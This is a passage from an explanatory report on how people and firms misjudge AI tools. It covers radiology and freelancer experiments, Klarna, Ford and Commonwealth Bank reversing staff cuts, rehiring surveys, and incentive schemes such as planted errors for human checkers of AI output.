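The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they double-counted the evidence in the X-ray that both had read. If the radiologist's 20% already reflects most of what the AI noticed, the right multiplier might be 3 instead of 16, and the radiologist who ends up at 50% has overreacted. These two mistakes push in opposite directions, so the final weight can be about right on average and still be wrong for most patients. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist rather than both.

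The stated probabilities measure what a radiologist thinks about the patient but reveal less about what they think of the AI. A radiologist who underrates the AI and one who overrates their own skill may state the same probabilities. That may be why this study and the fact-checking experiment in the first section gave different explanations for similar underuse of AI.

Other radiology studies have found the opposite problem. Qi and Wang cite one in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. A hospital can therefore have both problems at once, with radiologists ignoring the AI on some scans and following it on others where it is wrong.

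### Using AI less when an evaluator can see it

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, ran an experiment in which beliefs about the AI couldn't explain the difference between groups. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through the online marketplace Upwork. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. They first chose a category by themselves. If the AI suggested a different one, they could keep their answer or switch.

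All the workers read that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was true. They also read that it sometimes missed images that look easy to people, so that one strange error wouldn't discourage them from using it.

The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to do it again for $20. A human resources specialist scored the workers to help decide who got the offer. The workers knew that the specialist was told to consider only how accurate each of them would be on the same task with the same AI. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and these workers knew that the specialist would see this.

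| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. The workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but they gained nothing from it and became no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog cancelled 14% of the other group's switches at random, the benefit of having the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4. The workers whose use was visible gained 20.3 points, so their extra rejections of the AI's suggestions were no better than random ones.

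All the workers had the same information about the AI and were randomly assigned to groups, so the 2.7-point gap in final accuracy must come from the visibility. The workers feared looking bad. After the task, they could choose one trait for Almog to praise in public feedback on their profile. When the feedback would also mention how much they had used AI, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% otherwise.

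The fear was probably well founded. Almog later asked 93 of these workers to score 20 others for a similar job, and paid them according to their eventual partner's accuracy. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three suggestions therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than giving one wrong answer. Some of this penalty may be sensible, since a worker who reaches 80% accuracy with little AI help probably got more images right alone. But everyone in the second job would have the AI again, and its help had improved every worker's results in the first.

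Almog also tried to remove the fear by telling half of the workers whose AI use was visible that the specialist had heard about their strong record on Upwork. They still used the AI about as little as the other half. Many said the praise had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by relying on the AI less.

Reputation explains only part of the underuse. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have got 85% right. Workers whose AI use was hidden scored 5.9 points below that, and those whose use was visible scored 8.6 points below, so visibility accounts for about a third of the larger shortfall. Even when their AI use was hidden, workers kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements. Almog's averages imply that the AI was right in 68% to 82% of the disagreements and the worker in only 5% to 19%. These workers knew how good the AI was, so they probably overestimated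 their own answers or were reluctant to give them up.

### Measured beliefs and inferred ones

Almog's model of the workers' choice shows why behaviour alone can't identify a false belief. A worker who wants only to be accurate should switch whenever they are less sure of their own answer than they are of the AI's. If using the AI carries a penalty, they should switch only when their confidence is below

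believed AI competence − penalty

where the penalty is the amount of accuracy that would make up for one more use of the AI. The scores that workers gave each other imply a penalty of 0.36. A worker who knows that the AI is right 85% of the time and expects that penalty should switch only when less than 49% sure.

Suppose a manager finds that an employee keeps their own answer whenever it has a better than 75% chance of being right, although the AI is right 85% of the time. The employee may think the AI is right only 75% of the time. They may know its true accuracy but expect a penalty of 0.10 for using it. Or they may know its true accuracy, expect no penalty and overrate their own answers by 10 points. Showing the employee the AI's record would help only in the first case.

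Evidence from firms is also hard to interpret. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports that in one large field experiment, only 44% of the developers offered an AI coding tool at one company adopted it within 29 weeks. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand. Workers who didn't use the tools may have underestimated them, worried about their reputation, disliked the tools or had good reason to do the work themselves.

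| Experiment | Apparent mistake | What it measured about beliefs | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultants, 2023 | Relied on GPT-4 for a case it got wrong | Nothing direct; inferred from answers | Saving effort, convincing text |
| Copilot trial, 2023 | Underestimated the time saved | Estimated gain afterwards | None needed; the task was fixed |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Used AI where it slowed them down | Forecast for each task, overall estimate afterwards | Comfort, hourly pay, being in an experiment |
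| METR's second study | Unclear | Forecast for each task | Developers held back tasks |
| Recruiters, 2022 | Checked a better algorithm less | Inferred from time and choices | Saving effort |
| Radiologists, 2023 | Gave the AI too little weight | Probability of each disease | Overconfidence, double counting |
| Almog, 2026 | Rejected good suggestions | Told everyone the AI's true accuracy | Reputation |

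METR's 2025 trial provides the best evidence of people holding a false belief while doing ordinary work. When METR published its survey in May 2026, it knew of no other field experiment that had both asked people to estimate an outcome and measured that outcome for the same people. Almog provides the best evidence of a cause other than a false belief about the AI. The experiments with consultants and recruiters show that AI can make experienced people less accurate, and a false belief is a plausible reason in both.

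METR's trial doesn't show what the developers would have done with correct beliefs. To find out, researchers could tell a random half of the developers, partway through, how much AI was slowing them down on familiar tasks. If those developers then used AI less on such tasks, their false belief was a cause of the overuse. If they carried on as before, they were probably using AI because it made the work easier. Laboratory experiments like those described earlier come closer to this test because participants state a belief before each decision and get feedback after it. But these participants don't have an employer to impress or colleagues who have to review their work.

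## Firms that replaced staff with AI and reversed course

A manager who wrongly trusts an AI with a whole job may have more trouble correcting the mistake than a worker who wrongly trusts it with one task and can do the next one by hand, because the manager may already have let go of the person who knew how to do the job. Klarna, Ford and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia all relied on automation for work that they later returned, at least partly, to people.

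### Why a manager's mistake costs more

An AI may be good at most of a job's tasks and bad at the rest. In the first section's example, the worker costs $40 per task including errors, and the AI costs $2 plus $200 times its chance of error. Suppose that 80% of a job's tasks are routine, with an AI competence of 0.95, and 20% are difficult, with a competence of 0.50. The AI saves $28 on each routine task and loses $62 on each difficult one. If the worker gives the AI only the routine tasks, the firm saves an average of $22.40 per task. If a manager abolishes the job, the AI does every task and the average saving falls to $10. Abolishing the job would lose money if difficult tasks made up more than 31% of it.

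The manager may also expect much more than $10. Someone who has only watched the AI answer routine questions would forecast a saving of $28 per task. Workers who use the AI every day eventually run into the difficult tasks, whereas managers often decide from demonstrations and forecasts about work they don't do themselves. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, Associated Press, 2026) quotes two experts on what such forecasts leave out. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, thinks firms spend too little time finding out where people add value in a process. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, points to useful work that no job description mentions, such as impromptu meetings and building trust in a team. A manager who compares the AI with the written description will therefore underrate the employee. Employees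 could correct this, but a manager may ignore them even when they are right, because they have an interest in arguing that AI can't replace them.

Replacing a worker is also expensive to undo. Suppose the job covers 2,000 tasks a year, and the AI's competence is either 0.90, which saves $18 per task, or 0.70, which loses $22. The manager can replace the worker now, or keep the worker for six months while testing the AI. If the AI is good, waiting forgoes $18,000 in savings. If it is bad, replacing the worker now loses $22,000, plus perhaps $25,000 to recruit and train a successor. Replacing the worker now is better only if the chance that the AI is good exceeds 72%, compared with 55% if rehiring were free.

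### Klarna's customer service

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched a customer service chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024), chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the chatbot handled two thirds of customer chats, left customers as satisfied as human agents did, and cut repeat enquiries by 25%. Klarna expected to save $40 million that year. The agents it no longer needed worked for outside providers, so Klarna bought less of their time instead of laying off its own staff, although some later reports describe layoffs. Klarna had also stopped hiring, and its workforce was shrinking as employees left.

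Fortune (2024) reported that Siemiatkowski had an AI-generated version of himself present Klarna's results to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs, not just customer chat jobs.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in relying on its chatbot to cut costs, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive (2025), said customers had complained that the chatbot gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction. These accounts could both be true, because most enquiries are simple and average satisfaction can hide poor service on the rest.

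Klarna restored much less human customer service than readers of the headlines might assume. A spokesperson told Fortune that it had directly hired a "small number" of highly skilled people, and that it needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases. Meanwhile, the chatbot's work grew from the equivalent of 700 full-time agents at the start of 2025 to 853 by November, and Klarna put the total saving at $60 million. Third-quarter spending on customer service and operations rose 19% from a year earlier, from $42 million to $50 million, but the number of active users rose 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

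These figures come from Klarna itself, which had a reason to present its savings well because it went public in September 2025. If they are roughly right, Klarna overestimated the AI on difficult enquiries but not on the simple ones that make up most of the work. A manager who concluded from the coverage that chatbots had failed at Klarna would probably underestimate them.

### Ford's quality control

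By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. In June 2026, Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, told reporters that Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, the vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements (TTNews, *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*). Experienced engineers had left before anyone could transfer what they knew to the systems, so the tools amplified poor inputs instead of catching design flaws (Stan, 2026, *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*).

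Over three years, Ford added about 350 veteran specialists. They run mandatory design reviews, look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools.

Retellings of the Ford case simplified it. *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) says Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, also says Ford replaced engineers with AI. But Ford said in a statement, quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Some were former employees, while others came from suppliers or had never left, so fewer than 350 people came back. The executives described neglecting experience,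 not dismissing engineers to make room for AI.

Ford also kept its AI. A system that uses smartphone cameras to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line now runs in 33 plants. Ford seems to have concluded that AI is good at inspecting connections but needs help from experienced engineers to find flaws in a design.

It's unclear how much the veterans improved quality. In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the Initial Quality Study by the research firm J.D. Power, which counts the problems owners report in the first 90 days. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before (Pickup Truck Talk's *Wait, What?* (2026)). But JD Power (2026) found that quality had improved across the industry. Ford also put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one leader in 2023, which could have improved quality regardless of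 what the AI did. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States in June. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator and expects them to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones.

Executives explaining years of poor quality may also find it easier to blame a tool than their own decisions. Ford began adding veteran engineers around 2023, so the systems that disappointed it were older than today's frontier models. The case is better evidence of how a firm misjudged its engineers than of what AI can do in 2026.

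### The Commonwealth Bank's call centre

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest bank, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to handle calls. It attributed the cuts to a fall of 2,000 calls a week (ITPro). The Finance Sector Union reported in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

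In August the bank backed down. It told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between staying in their jobs, moving within the bank and taking redundancy.

According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. If so, they may have misjudged the workload more than the bot's ability. Even a bot that resolves every call it takes won't make any staff redundant if the remaining calls grow fast enough.

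The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week would justify only a fraction of the 45 job cuts. It works out to about 44 calls a week per job, or nine per working day, and someone who answers phones full time usually takes several times as many.

This mistake was easy to correct because the bank reversed it within weeks, while the employees were still there. They could see the queue of calls, and their union could force the bank to discuss it. Klarna's outsourced agents were in a weaker position to object.

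### How common reversals are

Nobody knows how often firms replace people with AI and then reverse course. Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at the testing company SHL, told the Associated Press that firms don't always publicise their reversals, since shareholders may have liked the original cuts. Most of the available figures come from surveys and forecasts by companies that sell related services. *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, describes how SHL and Orgvue produced their figures. *AI rebounding* (Hong, Fortune, 2026) reports Robert Half's figures, and *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026) reports Gartner's.

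| Publisher and its business | Basis | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHL, tests for hiring and developing staff | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK, June and July 2026 | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back (19.1% in the US) |
| Robert Half, recruitment | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI, July 2026 | 32% had to reinstate the same or similar roles |
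| Orgvue, workforce-planning software | 300 US human resources managers, September 2025 | 32% of organisations that cut jobs in expectation of AI savings later rehired |
| Gartner, business advice | A forecast, September 2026 | Firms will need to rehire 30% of the employees they replace with AI by 2029 |

SHL's American figure can't be literally true. The United States has about 160 million employed people, so 19.1% would mean that firms had replaced about 30 million of them with AI and then asked them back. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoffs, found that employers cited AI in about 176,000 announced job cuts in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026 combined. That count misses cuts that firms never announce or explain, but those can't account for so large a gap. Many respondents probably counted themselves as replaced when AI had taken over some of their tasks, or answered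 carelessly. Hong's headline also wrongly presents the figure as a share of replaced workers, when it is a share of all the American respondents.

The survey is slightly more useful on what it takes to get people back. Of the about 326 respondents who said their employer had asked them to return, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. These are only stated demands, and the group probably includes many people who had never lost a job.

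Robert Half's question is better because it went to managers at firms that had cut jobs. But it counts a firm that cut 100 jobs and restored two the same as one that restored them all. The reasons managers gave also don't all suggest that firms misjudged AI. While 40% cited knowledge of the organisation that AI couldn't replace and 38% cited a need for more human oversight than expected, 39% cited increased business demand. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports earlier Robert Half figures in which 35% of hiring managers were disappointed by the productivity gains. This is evidence that some firms expected more than they got, but it doesn't show how much more.

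Gartner's 30% is a prediction about 2029, not a count of people who have returned. Even if it comes true, firms won't need to rehire the other 70%. TechSpot also reports that Gartner expects half of the companies that cut customer service staff to refill the jobs by 2027, and that Forrester expects firms to quietly reverse about half of AI-attributed layoffs. People often repeat such forecasts as if they were facts.

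In October 2025, Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders and found that only 20% had reduced headcount while moving to AI. If about a third of those later rehired, as the Robert Half and Orgvue surveys suggest, roughly one customer service department in 15 has cut jobs and restored some of them. The surveys covered different people and used different questions, so the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

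### Other reasons for a reversal

A firm that rehires may have cut staff to save money rather than because it overestimated AI. It may have given AI as the reason because investors prefer hearing about technology to hearing about falling budgets. The Finance Sector Union accused the Commonwealth Bank of using AI as a cover for cost-cutting, and Information Age noted that the bank had recently hired over 100 software engineers in India after firing hundreds in Australia. Leggett wondered how far Klarna's cuts were meant to look good before it went public. Challenger's count of AI-related cuts relies on the reasons employers give, so pretexts would inflate it too.

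If a firm only pretended to rely on AI, rehiring shows that it misjudged how many people it needed, and better information about the AI wouldn't have prevented the cut. Distinguishing this from a real mistake about AI would require managers' forecasts from before the cuts, such as how many enquiries they expected the chatbot to resolve. Among these cases, the Commonwealth Bank's call figures come closest to that evidence, but they are consistent with both explanations.

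A firm can also raise the quality it requires, which lowers the AI's competence even if its output stays the same. A higher error cost has a similar effect because it raises the cutoff. Ford made quality its main priority while it was adding veterans, so part of its reversal may reflect a stricter standard. Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that Klarna customers should always be able to speak to a person, but he had told CBS News nearly the same thing in 2024. Klarna's stated standard therefore changed less than the coverage implies.

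News coverage can make these reversals seem either more or less common than they are. An embarrassed company makes a better story than one whose chatbot works well enough, and the same few names, especially Klarna and Ford, keep coming up. Companies that quietly refill jobs under new titles go unreported. The documented cases can therefore show how such mistakes happen, but not how often.

### Firms that hold back

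Some firms make the opposite mistake and keep people on tasks that AI could do better or more cheaply. For the 0.90 AI and the 2,000-task job described above, this wastes $36,000 a year. But it leads to no recalls, complaints or rehiring, so it's much harder to document than a reversal.

In *Delegating to AI* (2026), a Harvard Business School working paper summarised by Antoine Buteau, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning studied the decision to hold back from delegating work to AI. They surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups, two thirds of which sell a product or service that includes generative AI. The founders estimated how often AI could handle customer service enquiries as well as a skilled person. They also rated separately how likely they would be to give the work to people using AI, to people alone and to AI alone. The average probabilities were 74%, 42% and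 39% respectively.

Founders who thought AI was more capable were more willing to let it work alone, but this willingness still varied widely among founders with similar beliefs. Colaiacovo and Koning also randomly assigned the founders to see either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI does customer service. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised beliefs about AI by about 5 percentage points and willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4.

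If the information affected willingness only by changing beliefs, each extra point of belief raised willingness by about 0.8 points. Beliefs therefore matter a good deal, though they explain only a minority of the differences between founders. The rest could come from attitudes to risk, worries about the brand, or a wish to stay close to customers.

These differences aren't necessarily mistakes. Under the cutoff rule, two founders who agree about the AI should choose differently if errors cost one of them far more. Some of the variation may be noise, since people don't state their beliefs precisely. But a founder who holds back out of general unease, rather than because errors would be expensive, is losing money that a better AI won't recover. A report on the AI's accuracy may not change their mind. The founders stated what they would do in a hypothetical case, so nobody knows how many actually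 hold back for this reason.

The founders' estimates of what they had gained vary just as much. Those who used generative AI estimated that without it they would have needed, on average, 55% more employees to produce the same output, but the median estimate was 17% and the most common was zero. Founders who had deliberately built AI into workflows put the figure at 91%, compared with 24% where staff used it informally. The informal firms may have missed large gains, but the gap could also arise because firms where AI is more useful have more reason to reorganise around it. Founders may also overestimate their savings, as the developers in METR's study did.

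Customers are another reason for firms to hold back from automation. SHRM (2026), the American association of human resources professionals, estimated that 60.4% of US jobs have at least one nontechnical barrier to automation, most often that clients prefer a person. Only 5.1% of jobs were at least half automated and had no such barrier. If clients would leave, keeping a person is sensible even when the AI is equally accurate. But managers can misjudge what clients will accept just as badly as they can misjudge the AI. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with its chatbot as with human agents. A firm that never offers a chatbot won't find out whether its own customers would be as satisfied with one.

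## Paying people to check work that is usually right

Many firms that keep a person on a task want them to check the AI's work. The better the AI is, the less often a close check finds an error, so checkers have less reason to look closely. Firms must therefore pay more to motivate checkers as the AI's errors become rarer, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox.

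### Why the bonus grows as errors get rarer

A firm usually can't see how carefully a checker reads. It can often find out later whether the finished output was right, and pay a bonus if it was. Suppose that checking an item takes a minute, costs the checker $1 of effort and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI gets 10% of items wrong, the check raises the chance of a right output by 0.10 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. A bonus of less than $20 therefore isn't worth the effort. In general,

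bonus needed = marginal cost of effort / (AI's error rate × marginal gain in detection)

The bonus is $200 when the error rate is 1% and $2,000 when it is 0.1%. The firm also pays it on almost every item, because almost every output is right whether or not anyone checked it.

A checker's incentive depends on how often they believe the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the checker knows this, a $40 bonus is enough to motivate a check that costs them $1. A checker who thinks the rate is 1% expects only 20 cents from the same bonus, and needs $200. Checkers who overestimate the AI are therefore less careful at any given pay and more expensive to motivate.

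The paradox depends on the firm being unable to fine the checker. At an error rate of 0.1%, a $2,000 fine for each error that gets through would give the same incentive as the $2,000 bonus. A careful checker would pay an average of $1 per item in fines, so a wage of $2 per item would cover both the fines and the effort. But few employees could pay such fines, and many would refuse the job.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) ask whether a better-designed bonus would help. They show that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the average payment must grow at least as fast as 1 divided by the error rate. For any other rule based only on which outputs were correct, they derive a lower bound that grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1 divided by the error rate rises a hundredfold,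 while its logarithm rises threefold.

Their proof of the second result assumes that the firm uses one payment rule for every error rate. A firm that knows the rate can avoid the bound by paying for batches. Suppose it pays a single bonus if all 1,000 items in a batch are right. At an error rate of 0.1%, checking everything raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus from 37% to 61%, so a bonus of about $4,200 is enough to justify $1,000 of effort. The firm pays about $2.50 per item on average instead of nearly $2,000.

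Paying by the batch requires the firm to learn whether every one of the 1,000 outputs was right, and a careful checker still loses the whole bonus four times in ten. The scheme also works only if the checker's estimate of the error rate is roughly right. Someone who thinks the rate is ten times higher than it is expects to lose the bonus even after checking, and someone who thinks it is ten times lower expects to earn it without checking, so neither would check.

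### When AI makes careless work easier

AI can raise what a firm must pay for careful work by reducing the effort that careless work takes. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who can work carefully and always succeed, or work quickly and succeed only sometimes. Suppose a success is worth $100 to the firm. Careful work takes effort that the worker values at $10, while quick work takes $6 of effort and succeeds 80% of the time. The firm has to pay $20 per success for the worker to choose careful work. Its profit is then $80, compared with an average of $74 if it accepts quick work.

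AI then cuts the cost of careful work to $9 and of quick work to $2. The firm now has to pay $35 per success to get careful work, which leaves it $65. It earns more, $78, by accepting quick work and paying $2 on average. That is $2 less than it earned before the AI, and the worker's gain falls from $10 to nothing. The firm may not be able to avoid this by refusing the AI, since a worker on the old $20 contract would gain by secretly using it and working quickly.

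These figures assume that the AI saves more effort on quick work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues base this on studies of writing and customer support, where AI helped people most in reaching an acceptable standard. An AI that helped people find errors would save more effort on careful work instead. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, identify an effect closer to Bastani and Cachon's, in which a better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. In the pre-AI example, if quick work succeeded 90% of the time, the firm would have to pay $40 per success instead of $20.

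### How firms might respond

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms facing the paradox may limit or delay their use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Choosing a less reliable AI makes sense only if checkers catch nearly every error. If the $1 check caught every error, people would need a $10 bonus to check an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and a $100 bonus to check one that is wrong 1% of the time. The finished work would be equally good, so the firm would prefer the worse AI. But if the check catches half the errors, the worse AI still leaves 5% of items wrong, while the better AI leaves 1% wrong without any checking.

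The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Uneven competence causes a lot of trouble when people can't see it, but it makes checking much cheaper when they can. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 items. If any item could contain an error, the firm has to offer $200 on every item, or about $199,000 in all. If all ten errors are among 100 items that everyone can recognise as risky, the error rate there is 10%, and the firm pays about $1,900 to catch the same number of errors.

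### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying for something other than a right final output. With a fixed probability, the firm makes the AI's output on an item wrong on purpose. The firm already knows the right answer, and it pays a reward if the checker finds and corrects the error. Checkers know how often this happens but not on which items, so they have to check every item as if the error might be there. They choose their effort so that

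planting rate × value of the reward × marginal gain in detection = marginal cost of effort

The required reward doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. If the firm plants errors in 5% of items, the $1 check requires a reward of 1 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $40 per catch, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

The table compares this with a bonus for correct outputs and with a simpler alternative, a bounty for each real error the checker catches.

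| AI's error rate | Bonus for each right output | Bounty for each real error caught | Reward for each planted error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 1% | $200 | $200 | $40 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $40 |
| Average pay per item at 0.1% | $1,999 | $1 | $1 |

The bounty also avoids the paradox, because the firm no longer pays for outputs that were right all along. But a $2,000 bounty that a checker earns once in 2,000 items gives little daily motivation, and it tempts people to introduce errors in order to find them. It also works only if the checker has a correct belief about how often the AI errs. Planted errors remove that requirement because the firm announces how often it plants them, so even a checker who is convinced that the AI never makes mistakes has a reason to look.

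Planting errors also costs money. In this example, checkers spend 5% of their time on items whose answers the firm already has, and someone has to create the errors and remove the ones checkers miss.

Yin and colleagues estimate that the scheme cuts the budget for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. They tested it with simulated workers whose behavior largely matched the theory, so the estimates show how the scheme performs if the theory is right. Nobody has yet tested whether real checkers respond this way.

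### If checkers can recognise the planted errors

The scheme fails if checkers can tell planted errors from ordinary items without checking. They would then correct the planted errors, collect the rewards and approve everything else unchecked.

The incentive to check weakens when checkers can recognize some of the planted errors at a glance. Suppose the firm plants 50 errors among 1,000 items and checkers spot a third of them this way. About 33 remain among the 983 items that look ordinary, a rate of 3.4%, so the reward has to rise from $40 to about $60 to preserve the incentive. If checkers spot nine in ten, it has to rise to about $380.

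Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to create planted errors. A firm can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors that look artificial. Or it can reuse real AI mistakes that somebody later corrected. These look genuine, but a firm with a very good AI has few of them, and they go out of date when a new model fails in different ways.

Some audits don't need planted errors. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which studies the people who label data for training AI, compares two of them. One counts how often the labeller agrees with experts, and the other has the labeller do the same item twice and checks whether the answers match. The repetition audit would work poorly for people checking an AI, because somebody who always accepts the AI's answer is perfectly consistent.

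### Evidence from airports

For decades, airport X-ray systems have planted images of guns, knives and bombs in the images of passengers' bags and recorded whether the security officer notices them. The officer learns immediately whether a threat was planted. European Union rules require extra training for officers who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores.

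Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images of threats that 728 officers at one European airport saw over four years. The system planted one in about 2.9% of bags. Officers who caught more planted threats were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them, so the scores give some indication of how well officers do the actual job.

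However, the scores are noisy. Each officer had to be shown about 100 planted images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. With images planted in 2.9% of bags, that takes about 3,400 bags per officer. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. An office worker who checks 50 documents a day, 5% of them with planted errors, would need over three months to see 170 planted errors.

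This study measured whether planted threats reveal skill. It didn't compare officers who were shown planted threats with officers who weren't, or officers whose pay depended on their scores with officers whose pay didn't. So it supports using planted errors to test checkers, but it doesn't show whether paying for catches makes people look harder.

Officers can sometimes recognise the planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 of them, and the officers judged 34% unrealistic. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a purse where no attacker would leave it. The officers judged 65% of threats among loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of threats inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the officers' 88% success rate on planted threats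 probably overstates how many real ones they would find. But the officers in this study had plenty of time and could ask to see where the threat was, so they may recognise fewer planted images during a normal shift.

### What planting does to attention

Rare errors are hard to find even for people who are trying. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage in which people missed four times the share of threats when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Planting errors might help just by making errors more common.

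Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find rare ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of 250 ordinary trials had a T. Some students also got 50 extra trials with a planted T, spread among the others, and the rest got a block of 50 extra trials in which half had a T. Both additions helped students find more of the ordinary Ts, without more false alarms. In later experiments, the benefit came from targets seeming more common, not from feedback alone, and was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. If the same holds for office work, planting invented citations would do little to help checkers find wrong totals.

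Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

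In theory, a firm gets the same effort whether it plants errors in 1% of items and pays $200 per catch or plants them in 5% and pays $40. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards helped people find rare targets, but how often a target appeared mattered more than the size of the reward. Firms should therefore probably plant more errors and pay less per catch, even though this takes more of the checkers' time.

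### Paying people to do the work themselves

A firm could instead pay people extra for answering without the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

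| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

People responded strongly to the bonuses, but often by submitting the AI's answer and collecting the money. Several said so openly. The bonus on every image rewarded people for claiming independent effort, which nobody could verify.

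The targeted bonus did better, especially on images where people tend to beat the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but these differences are small compared with those between participants, and with 60 people in each group they could be due to chance. The targeted group also finished fewer images, so it averaged about 15 right answers per person, compared with 16 in the group with no bonus. The targeted bonus therefore only makes sense if a wrong answer is worse than an unfinished one.

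### Paying AI providers for inspected quality

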